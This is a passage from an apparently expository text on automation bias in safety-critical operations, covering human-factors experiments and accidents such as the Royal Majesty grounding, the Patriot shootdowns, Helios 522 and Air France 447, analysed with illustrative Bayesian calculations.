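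The calculation used earlier for the tank can test a decision without relying on its outcome. It can be applied to the second officer's decision when the buoy failed to appear, using figures assumed for illustration. Given the GPS's record, the odds that the ship was miles off track were 1 to 10,000. An officer on track in clear weather fails to find a lit buoy 1 time in 50, while an officer miles off track never finds it. The missing buoy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises the odds to 1 to 200. The second officer would still have been right to believe that the ship was almost certainly on course.

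But a check against Loran-C might have cost $5 of his time, while a grounding could be expected to cost millions. With a loss of $7 million, M/N is 1.4 million and the product is 7,000, far above the threshold of 1 that justifies a check. Even if the starting odds were a hundred times smaller, the product would still be 70. So Lützhöft and Dekker can be right that his belief was reasonable, and the NTSB can also be right that he should have checked.

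This criticism of him is limited, because similar calculations would justify many other checks on a ship's bridge, and he could not do them all. Lützhöft and Dekker also note that two sets of coordinates are hard to compare without plotting them. International standards and the autopilot's manual called for cross-checking, but the captain's bridge procedures and the company's circular on officers' duties did not. The circular required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not specify how.

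### What investigators can establish about cause

Investigators can usually establish why a system was silent, because they can examine and test it. Raytheon, which made the ship's GPS receiver, tested it after the grounding and confirmed that it sent estimated positions when the cable came apart. The FAA replayed the LaGuardia surveillance data. Investigators can often use recordings, charts and alarm settings to determine which cues were present and when. They can sometimes work out what a different setting would have done, as the NTSB did with the depth alarm.

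What an operator noticed, and why, is much less certain, because investigators rely largely on testimony from people who know the outcome and may face blame. The chief officer's account of his Loran-C comparisons is one example. Confessions can also mislead. Eighteen minutes after the LaGuardia collision, a controller told another pilot, "I messed up" (KSL's *2 air traffic controllers left work early the night of crash*). His remark reflects how he felt once he knew the result, but it doesn't show whether staffing, the missing tracks or the double workload led him to give the clearance.

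Investigators also study mainly the occasions that ended badly. If 95% of crews who ran aground had plotted their positions from GPS alone, but so had 95% of crews on safe voyages, the habit would not distinguish the two groups and its likelihood ratio would be 1. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew had normally used the GPS for three years without a grounding, and Buncefield's supervisors had worked with a sticking gauge for three months. In both cases the habit mattered because it coincided with another fault, and one could no longer compensate for the other.

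The same reasoning limits what the LaGuardia accident can show about over-reliance. The tower's alarm did not sound, but nothing in the preliminary report suggests that the controller was waiting for it, and he noticed the conflict without it. The truck's crew relied on a clearance from a person. On present evidence, the accident belongs with the others because the system had a blind spot, not because anyone relied too heavily on its silence.

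To find out whether automation made an accident more likely, researchers would have to compare similar operators with and without it, or at least the accident with uneventful trips. For driving systems, this comparison requires records of where drivers look, when the system is on and what it detects. At the BlueCruise hearing, the NTSB noted that no US federal rule requires these systems to record data, even during a crash.

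## When the aid contradicts other evidence

The alarms in those accidents did not sound. An automated system can also give a wrong warning or diagnosis, and operators sometimes act on it even when their own instruments show no problem or a different one.

A tank operator who shuts down in response to an alarm while the gauge reads a normal 70 may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have read it but trusted the alarm more, which psychologists call discounting. The action is the same in all three cases, so an experimenter has to find out what people looked at and how they interpreted it.

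Discounting can be sensible. If the gauge has its own sensor and is as accurate as the alarm, a normal reading cancels the alarm, and the risk of overheating returns to 1 in 1,000. At the costs used earlier, shutting down and carrying on are then equally good on average. The operator should shut down if the gauge is slightly less accurate than the alarm, and carry on if it is slightly more accurate. To show that people follow a machine when they shouldn't, experimenters therefore need contrary evidence that clearly outweighs the warning.

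### A false engine fire

In a simulator study reported by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1998, airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire. Every pilot shut the engine down, although other signs that normally accompany a fire were absent. Afterwards, 67% of them remembered supporting indications that had not been there.

The shutdowns alone are weak evidence of bias. Pilots learn to treat a fire message as urgent. An airliner can fly on its remaining engines, so shutting down a healthy engine is usually much less dangerous than leaving a burning one running. A pilot who noticed that other evidence contradicted the message could reasonably have shut down the engine too.

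The false memories suggest that most of these pilots saw no conflict between the warning and the other evidence. But the memories do not show whether a pilot misread the instruments at the time or filled in the missing signs later to fit the decision. The latter would be a form of confirmation. Because every pilot shut the engine down, the experiment also cannot show how people who follow a false warning differ from those who resist one.

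### Knowing how accurate each source is

In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, the aid failed to announce some events and gave six wrong prompts, each contradicted by the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told the students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not. Students who had the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. In a second experiment with the same task, the average was 3.25.

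The students had no good reason to make these errors, because the gauges were always accurate and should have overridden the aid whenever the two disagreed. All of the students correctly recalled afterwards that they had been told the gauges were accurate. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more of these errors (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong prompts made fewer (−0.44), but catching a wrong prompt would itself lower a student's opinion of it.

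Skitka used written scenarios to test whether people discount instrument readings they have definitely seen. In one, modelled on a 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 70 students imagined being pilots who had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer showed engine 1 on fire, while the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down under 18 sets of conditions, which combined three levels of stated accuracy for the computer, three for the gauges, and whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

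The students mostly followed the more reliable source. When the gauges and the computer were equally reliable, the students split about evenly between them, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Skitka concluded that the students in the earlier experiments had probably acted on prompts without looking further, rather than reading the gauges and discounting them.

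That average combines groups with opposite tendencies. Scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so one group followed the computer in about 12 of the 18 choices and another followed the gauges in about 12. The scenarios also supplied both readings and their accuracy, and gathering that evidence is much of an operator's work. The results show that people can weigh an aid sensibly against instruments when they already have the evidence.

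The scenarios also raised the possibility that students made commission errors simply because they preferred to act. In the simulated task, the wrong prompts always called for action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing. In two further scenarios, one about a car and one about a nuclear reactor, either the computer or the gauges reported trouble while the other showed none.

The 61 students in the reactor scenario chose to shut the reactor down about 68% of the time when the computer reported overheating and 69% when the gauges did. They followed whichever source reported a problem, and this tendency was stronger when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the car scenario, the 69 students were more willing to stop for a reported engine fault in a safe neighbourhood than in a dangerous one.

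Skitka calls this an action bias, because people often acted on the less reliable source. Their choice looks more reasonable under the rule for weighing stakes. Suppose the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, the gauges are right 90% of the time and show none, and overheating was as likely as not beforehand. The odds of overheating are then 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Shutting down is the better choice if a missed overheating is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless shutdown, which it surely is if radioactivity could escape. For a rarer fault, a miss would have to be worse by a larger factor, but following the more reliable source is not always the best policy.

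People sometimes keep trusting a machine's output for years despite strong contrary evidence. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Trusting the accounts meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters had committed theft and fraud. Nobody had to decide in seconds, and the contrary evidence grew with each new case. Kahn and colleagues present the affair as automation bias, but they also quote a researcher who calls it a "gross failure of management". An organisation may have reasons to defend its system that have little to do with how people weigh evidence.

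### Opening the data without taking it in

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded whether people looked at the contrary evidence, which Skitka had to infer from their choices. Participants supervised a simulated space-capsule life-support system that automatically controlled oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When a fault set off the alarm, they had to identify the cause, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, and order the right repair. At the same time, they had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

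Participants had to click on a tank level, flow or history graph to see it, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. The computer log therefore showed which readings each person had opened before ordering a repair. The researchers had also worked out which readings a person needed to check each diagnosis. Most faults took two to four readings to check, and for the hardest the participant also had to adjust the system and watch what happened.

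In the first experiment, 56 engineering students practised finding faults by hand and passed a test on the procedures. An aid then diagnosed each fault for 42 of them, while the other 14 continued without one. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis.

The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly. Students using it ordered the correct repair on the first attempt in nearly every case, compared with about 91% of cases for the unaided group. The aided students checked carefully, opening on average 93.5% of the necessary readings. When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 aided students (43%) accepted it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

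Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but the other 11 had. The log showed that while the aid was right, students who later caught its error spent no more time on each reading than those who did not. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error spent longer on each reading, while those who accepted the diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues doubted that these students had discounted the readings, because the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis and the students knew the system well. They thought it more likely that the students had checked the readings without paying attention to them.

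A second experiment tested this with 88 students, all using the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the repair once the student approved it. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
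| Students given a wrong diagnosis | 42 | 88 |
| Accepted it | 18 | 11 |
| Accepted it without opening all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Accepted it after opening all of them | 11 | 5 |
| Opened all of them and could report the contradiction | Not asked | 1 |
| Opened all of them and could not report it | Not asked | 4 |

Three of the last four students remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the flow they had opened was much lower. The one student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

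What students remember may not match what they saw at the time. A student could have read the low flow correctly, approved the diagnosis and then remembered a normal flow because it fitted the diagnosis. The timing data from the first experiment help because they do not depend on memory, and they show no sign that the students who accepted the diagnosis paused over the contradiction.

The samples are small. If 18 of 42 students accept a wrong diagnosis, the true rate for such students could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 58%. The rate was lower in the second experiment, partly because half of the students had already seen the aid fail once. Of the 44 who had not, nine accepted the wrong diagnosis. Earlier studies with the same simulation found rates from 21% to 75%. The evidence about why people accept a wrong diagnosis is even weaker, because it comes from only five students. Four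 of them looked without taking in what they saw, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% to nearly everyone.

The students also had little to lose, since they received €70 for completing the study and no one's air supply was at risk. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, but they might also make people more afraid to reject a diagnosis that could be right. The students also used the aid only briefly. Those who had seen five correct diagnoses were no less likely to be misled than those who had seen 20, but both numbers are too small to show much about an aid that has been right for years.

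### Ice on the wings or the tail

The contradictory readings in the life-support task were clear once a student had opened them, but in an aircraft the evidence against an aid may be a faint sensation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested pilots in a simulator on encounters with ice, which can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Ice on either can cause a stall, but a pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tailplane stall.

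Pilots can feel some difference between the two through the aircraft's movement and the controls, but the cues are weak. Some pilots in the experiment also had an aid. According to Manzey and colleagues, one version showed where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it.

| Aid | Encounters that ended in a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

Pilots without an aid avoided a stall in 70% of encounters, so what they saw and felt must have been of some use. Pilots with a wrong aid lost nearly all of that benefit. A failure to check does not easily explain this, because pilots can feel the controls shake without having to look anything up. The stall rates do not show whether the pilots noticed the sensations and discounted them or were too busy with the display to register them.

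If the pilots did discount what they felt, they may have been right to. A pilot with a weak sensation and a usually accurate display should normally follow the display, and will then stall when it is wrong. The stall rates allow a rough estimate of how accurate the aid must be to justify following it. If it is right a share p of the time, the overall stall rate is 0.18p + 0.89(1 − p), which falls below 30% only when p is above about 83%. An aid that was right nine times in ten would bring the rate down to about 25%, a modest gain given how dangerous its rare errors are. The calculation assumes that pilots would follow every aid as readily as this one, although they would probably learn to distrust a poor one. Later icing research tried giving pilots the aid's confidence level in each case.

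Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a military command task, where wrong advice hurt decisions most when the aid recommended a single best option. The life-support simulation did not show this pattern: 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid only diagnosed the fault, 50% when it also listed what to do, and 36% when it could carry out the repair as well. With 14 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Time may matter too, since a pilot near a stall has less opportunity to question a recommendation than a student who can spend half a minute on a fault.

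### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Air defence crews also have little time, and they may not see the evidence that contradicts their system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system, which automatically classifies the objects its radar tracks, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They received no reply and fired.

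The crew's check added little, because the system's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply. A crew that took the lack of a reply as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice, like a tank operator who compares the alarm with a gauge on the same sensor. A friendly aircraft could also fail to reply. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not show. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that coalition aircraft were using.

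The crew lacked the best evidence against the warning, a wider picture of the aircraft in the area. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

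Base rates should also have counted against the warning. The US Defense Science Board (2005) noted that the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties. But real targets were so rare that these two made up 18% of the US Patriot units' 11 engagements, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The Board described the operating procedure as largely automatic. It suited heavy missile attacks, when most objects on the radar would be hostile, but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

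The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. Official and expert accounts of this shootdown differ. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A second battery nearer the front then detected the aircraft and also classified it as a missile. Each unit's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

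John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

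The accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered the launch, and the public sources do not settle the question. If Central Command is right, several operators followed a wrong classification that seemed to have independent support. But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared. If Hawley is right, the final step was a misunderstanding about what the system would do, and the case is less useful for understanding how people weigh evidence.

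Hawley considers both shootdowns cases of automation bias but warns against putting too much blame on the operators. Operational tests had shown years earlier that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training, which was mostly rote drills, did not cover this. Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed IFF, whereas the British board also listed the system's broad missile criteria, the firing doctrine and the crew's training as contributory factors.

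The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the system. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had a minute to decide whether to fire, but they had almost no information independent of the system on which to base that decision.

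## How an earlier interpretation changes the reading of later cues

The Patriot crews had to judge a single warning in about a minute. Operators usually receive evidence more slowly and in pieces, and they already have an interpretation of the situation when a new cue arrives. That interpretation affects how they read the cue. Sometimes it should, but it can also lead them to ignore a hazard that the cues together make quite likely.

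### When the earlier account should win

Suppose the tank's cooling pump develops a serious fault on 1 shift in 100, so the odds of a fault are 1 to 99 before the operator notices anything. The pump then sounds a little rough, and a failing pump is three times as likely to sound this way as a healthy one. The odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%. The operator should still believe the pump is healthy, because one weak cue can't outweigh a record of 99 good shifts in 100.

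A well-founded belief can also change what a cue means. If the gauge drops to zero while the tank is visibly steaming, the operator is right to conclude that the gauge has failed. If a mechanic fitted new mountings yesterday, and new mountings are noisy for a few days, a healthy pump is almost as likely to sound rough as a failing one, and the sound's likelihood ratio falls towards 1. In both cases the operator's explanation rests on evidence separate from the cue, the steam in the first and the mechanic's visit in the second.

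This reasoning fails when the earlier explanation has no such support. Suppose again that the previous shift blamed a reading of 74 on warm weather without checking the weather. If the next operator uses that explanation to dismiss a reading of 76, they are ignoring one reading because of a guess about another, and the guess is no more likely to be true than it was eight hours earlier.

Operators who start with a reasonable interpretation can still go wrong by misreading later cues to fit it, dismissing cues one at a time without considering them together, or failing to look for cues that would show it to be wrong.

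### Four weak cues

Suppose the operator notices four signs during the shift: the pump sounds rough, it started slowly, its seal is leaking a little and its motor is hotter than usual. Each sign is three times as likely if the pump is failing as if it is not, and the signs are independent given the pump's true state. The table gives the fault probability that each of three operators would reach.

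| Cues so far | Adds each cue to the last | Judges each cue alone | Adds the cues but reads each at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| Two | 8.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Three | 21% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Four | 45% | 2.9% | 4.9% |

The operator who combines the cues is correct. Each cue triples the odds that the pump is failing, from 1:99 to 3:99, 9:99, 27:99 and finally 81:99, which is a probability of 45%. The operator who judges each cue alone interprets each one correctly but starts from the original 1% every time, and so is never alarmed. The operator who reads the cues at half strength believes that the pump is healthy, and so treats each cue as only 1.5 times as likely, instead of 3 times as likely, to come from a failing pump as from a healthy one.

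How much these errors matter depends on whether the operator can check for a fault. Suppose an unexpected failure would do $50,000 of damage, a needless repair costs $10,000, and an inspection that would reveal the fault costs $1,000. By the rule for weighing stakes, an inspection is worthwhile once the odds of a fault pass 1 to 50. The first cue is enough to pass that threshold, and even the operator who reads cues at half strength should inspect after the second. A repair without an inspection is worthwhile only once the odds pass 1 to 5, which takes three cues correctly added up, so the other two operators would never order one.

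The 45% figure assumes that the cues are independent. If a poor batch of grease produces all four in healthy pumps too, they tend to appear together, and seeing all four may be little more informative than seeing one. If they always appear together, the probability after all four is still 2.9%. An operator may therefore be right to dismiss several cues because one harmless cause would explain them all, if there is some evidence for that cause. There is more reason to worry if each cue needs a different harmless explanation.

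The cues may reach different people hours apart. On the *Royal Majesty*, the lookouts saw the unexpected lights and discoloured water, but it was the second officer who knew that a buoy was missing. At Buncefield, when a supervisor freed the sticking gauge without logging it, the next supervisor had one fault to explain instead of a series.

### Bending a cue to fit

Most laboratory evidence that people distort new information comes from studies of choice. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people interpreted new information in favour of the option they already preferred. This happened both when the experimenters gave people a reason to prefer one option at the start and when people started with no preference but came to favour one along the way.

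*Predecisional Distortion of Product Information* describes two experiments in which people learned about two invented brands one feature at a time, from information that did not clearly favour either. Once people began to prefer one brand, they judged the next feature as more favourable to it than they otherwise would have, even when they did not have to choose between the brands. This distortion was about twice as large as the tendency to defend a choice after making it. If operators behave similarly, a tentative diagnosis is enough to affect how they read the next cue, before they act on the diagnosis or tell anyone about it.

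Distortion of this kind makes the order of the evidence matter. Bayes' rule gives the same odds whichever cue comes first, but two people who distort each cue towards the option they currently favour can reach opposite conclusions if they see the same cues in a different order. *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice* reports this distortion in risky choices and in choices among more than two options. Because later information seems to support the option people favoured early on, they are especially likely to choose it. An automated system can also create the early preference, as when a pathologist sees an AI system's suggestion before examining the slide.

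Choosing a brand differs from diagnosing a fault because a shopper who leans towards a favourite loses little, and there is often no right answer. A juror's task is closer to diagnosis, since a verdict is a judgement about what happened. According to a press release on Newswise, Carlson and Russo found that prospective jurors distorted new evidence to favour whichever side they currently thought was ahead, and that they were more biased than students on nearly every measure. The researchers speculated that people distort new evidence because they want their beliefs to be coherent.

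These results show the direction of the error but not its size in a control room, where the sound of a rough pump might lose half its strength as evidence, as in the table, or only a tenth. The effect may also continue after the event, as it perhaps did for the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there.

### Looking for evidence against an account

An operator who reads every cue fairly can still go wrong by looking only where their current interpretation leads them to expect something. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three experiments in which people searching before a choice did not favour information that supported their preferred option, contrary to a long-standing claim in psychology. People also described their searches as a balance of positive and negative information. But they evaluated what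 they found in favour of their preference, both before and after choosing.

The third experiment did find a biased search after people had made their choice, so the method could detect one. If the pattern holds for diagnosis, an operator with a tentative explanation may look in the right places but misjudge what is there, while one who has already acted on the explanation may look mainly for signs that it was right.

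Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied how people handle emergencies in complex systems, used the term **fixation error** in 1990 for a failure to revise an assessment as the evidence changes. They described three patterns. Some people hold on to one explanation and cannot consider another. Some jump between many explanations but never reach the correct one. Others keep believing that nothing serious is wrong despite repeated signs that something is.

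Fixation is hard to avoid, according to the psychologist Gary Klein, because people make sense of a situation by fitting data to a frame, such as a story or a mental map. A few early cues suggest a frame, and that frame guides which other cues they look for and treat as relevant. When a cue does not fit, they may extend the frame, explain the cue away, question the frame or replace it. The truck crew at LaGuardia had clearance to cross the runway, so they could have explained away a radio call to stop by assuming it was for someone else.

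Operators ordinarily explain odd cues away as part of this process, and they are usually right, because most odd readings in a working plant are harmless. An operator with no frame would not know which of several hundred readings to look at. However, Klein's account does not cover when people will give up a frame, so it is more useful for describing an accident afterwards than for predicting one.

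### Carrying on with a plan

Researchers who study airline accidents, among them Judith Orasanu at NASA, describe a related problem called **plan continuation error**, in which a crew carries on with its original plan although conditions have changed enough to call for a different one. A typical case is continuing an approach to land in worsening weather. This differs from fixation, which is a failure to revise a belief, because the crew may know that the weather has got worse and continue anyway.

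Conditions often worsen gradually, and a crew that compares each change with the last may never compare the present with what it expected at the start. Few operators would begin a shift with a pump that had a 45% chance of failing, but they can reach that figure through four increases that each seem tolerable. Giving up the plan can also have a relatively larger downside near the end of a flight, when landing takes a few more minutes and diverting takes an hour. In the rule for weighing stakes, this is a larger N, the loss from responding when nothing is wrong, and it can justify accepting some extra risk. The time and fuel already used should not count, because changing the plan will not recover them.

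Accident reports cannot show how often crews make this error, because they leave out the flights that carried on and landed safely.

### Helios 522, 2005

On 14 August 2005 a Boeing 737 of the Cypriot airline Helios took off from Larnaca for Athens and Prague. The cabin did not pressurise properly, and the pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot took the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died. *Aircraft Accident Report Helios Airways Flight HCY522* (AAIASB, 2006), the Greek investigators' final report, found that the cabin pressure control switch was on manual instead of automatic from the start of the flight.

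A green light on the overhead panel showed that the switch was on manual. The crew had to check this panel before the flight and again after takeoff. The board thought they missed the setting partly because of what they expected to see. Pilots almost never find that switch on manual, a green light does not normally mean trouble, and a first officer may perform 40 to 80 actions from memory before a flight.

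At 12,040 feet, less than six minutes after takeoff, a horn sounded. It warned that the cabin air was as thin as at 10,000 feet or higher, and the crew should have put on oxygen masks. But the same horn also sounds on the ground if a crew begins a takeoff with the aircraft wrongly set up. The pilots briefly disconnected the autopilot, then disconnected the automatic throttle and pulled the throttles back, as they would to abandon a takeoff. The captain then radioed the company and reported a takeoff configuration warning. According to EASA (2009), the European aviation regulator, the crew took the horn for a false takeoff warning.

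Pilots hear the horn when they test it before takeoff, and most are unlikely ever to hear it for cabin pressure, so the takeoff warning was by far its more familiar meaning. However, the relevant base rate was for horns heard in flight. The takeoff warning should never sound then, so the horn meant low cabin pressure unless the warning system was faulty. The pilots seem to have relied on the more familiar meaning without taking into account that they were already in flight.

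Later cues could also fit the idea of minor equipment faults.

| Cue | How it could fit minor faults | How it fitted an unpressurised cabin |
|---|---|---|
| Horn at 12,040 feet | A false takeoff warning | The cabin altitude had passed 10,000 feet |
| Equipment cooling lights | A fault in the cooling fans | Thin air had triggered the low-flow detectors |
| Light showing that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped | The pilots may not have noticed it | The cabin altitude had passed 14,000 feet |
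| An engineer's question about whether pressure control was on automatic | Irrelevant to a cooling problem | It was on manual |

The cooling lights and the oxygen light came on at about the same time, and both triggered the same master caution light. Whichever came on first lit the master caution, which stayed on for 53 seconds, so the other produced no new alert. In one of two statements after the accident, the engineer on the radio said he had asked the captain to confirm that pressure control was on automatic. The captain answered by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling equipment were.

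Minor faults could explain these cues only if they happened to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that a false horn occurs on 1 flight in 10,000 and a cooling fault on 1 in 1,000. Both would occur by chance on about 1 flight in 10 million. If even 1 flight in a million climbed unpressurized, that would be ten times as common, and it would also explain the oxygen masks.

The pilots had little time to reason like this, and their ability to do so was fading. Their last radio transmission came less than eight minutes after the horn started. The board could not establish when lack of oxygen began to affect their judgement, so it is impossible to say how much of the error was due to fixation. The horn, which the crew never silenced, also made it harder to think. The button to silence it was next to the pressurisation panel, and the crew would have needed to recognise a pressure problem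 to use it. The board compared the crew's preoccupation with cooling to the way an L-1011 crew focused on a landing-gear indication before crashing in the Florida Everglades in 1972.

The board had to infer some of what the pilots believed, because the voice recorder had kept only the last 30 minutes of the flight and there was no recording of the captain's call to the company. It considered whether the captain, a German speaking English under stress, had understood the warning but called the horn by its more familiar name. It thought this unlikely because of what the crew did with the throttles and because the aircraft kept climbing. Levelling off would have delayed the flight by a few minutes and been sensible under almost any explanation of the horn.

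The FAA notes that the Helios accident called into question the assumptions that had allowed one horn to serve as both the cabin altitude warning and the takeoff configuration warning. In May 2025, another 737 crew interpreted the cabin altitude warning correctly. According to the UK's AAIB, they heard it shortly before beginning their descent to Edinburgh, put on their masks and made an emergency descent. They then found that both switches for the cabin's air supply were off. They had taken off long before, which may have made the takeoff meaning less likely to come to mind, but one case is not enough to separate that effect from the effects of two decades of changes since Helios.

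### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep, and the pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, according to the French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012).

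The captain was resting when the speed readings failed and the autopilot disconnected. One co-pilot took the controls and raised the nose. The other said that they had lost the speed readings and that the flight controls had switched to a backup mode, in which the computers no longer prevent a stall. The aircraft climbed and slowed.

| Time | Stall warning | Angle of attack | The flying pilot's inputs |
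|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 02:10:05 | Sounds briefly, twice | Not yet a sustained stall | Nose up |
| 02:10:51 | Starts to sound continuously | About 6 degrees and rising | Full thrust, nose up |
| About 02:11:45 | Stops after 54 seconds | Above 40 degrees | Nose up and left, for about 30 seconds |
| About 02:12:17 onwards | Starts again | Decreasing | Nose down |
| 02:14:28 | Impact with the sea | Above 35 degrees whenever the reading was valid | |

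The warning stopped because the stall was so deep that the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings that the warning depended on. When the pilot lowered the nose, the speed and angle readings became valid again and the warning returned. Because the warning had been silent after the wrong action, a pilot who judged each input by what the warning did next would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. Flying magazine reports that BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low speeds.

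The silence was consistent with both a recovery and a very deep stall, so it should not have outweighed the 54 seconds of warning before it. The altimeter reading was also evidence against a recovery, because the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. If the crew had already correctly concluded that the aircraft was stalled, they would have had good reason to distrust the silence. The captain, however, returned to the cockpit only seconds before the warning stopped.

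The evidence about what the crew believed is mostly what they did not say. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the warning, the shaking that comes before a stall or the stall itself, and that the A330 does not display the angle of attack directly. In DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), BEA's chief investigator, Alain Bouillard, said that the two co-pilots never understood that they were in a stall.

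The pilots recognised that the speed readings had failed but did not carry out the checklist for that failure, as Lacagnina points out in *Sustained Stall*. Their interpretation was correct, but it may have made the stall warning easier to dismiss, because a pilot who knows that the speeds are wrong can blame them for a warning that seems to depend on them. The warning that sounded for 54 seconds actually came from the angle-of-attack sensors, which the ice had not disabled. The displayed speeds had also recovered and agreed with one another within about 15 seconds of its start.

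The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer, may also have supported the nose-up inputs by directing the pilots to raise the nose. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports this possibility, but the flight recorder had not stored what the bars showed, so investigators had to reconstruct it. The recordings also do not show whether the pilots heard the stall warning and rejected it or were too overwhelmed to take it in.

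### The Washington collision, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on board. The first cause listed in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) is the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path. The report also cites the air traffic system's over-reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. The helicopter was above its route's maximum altitude, probably because its altimeter read about 100 feet too low.

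Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about a jet south of the Wilson Bridge that was circling to land on runway 33. The crew did not hear the word "circling" because of interference. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes a pilot responsible for staying clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller approved. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark.

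The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet. He had answered very quickly and never pointed the jet out to the pilot flying, although the crew had discussed cranes and other nearby objects. At that distance each aircraft was only a point of light. Visual separation was also the easiest way to continue on the planned route. Without it, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, which often meant holding helicopters back.

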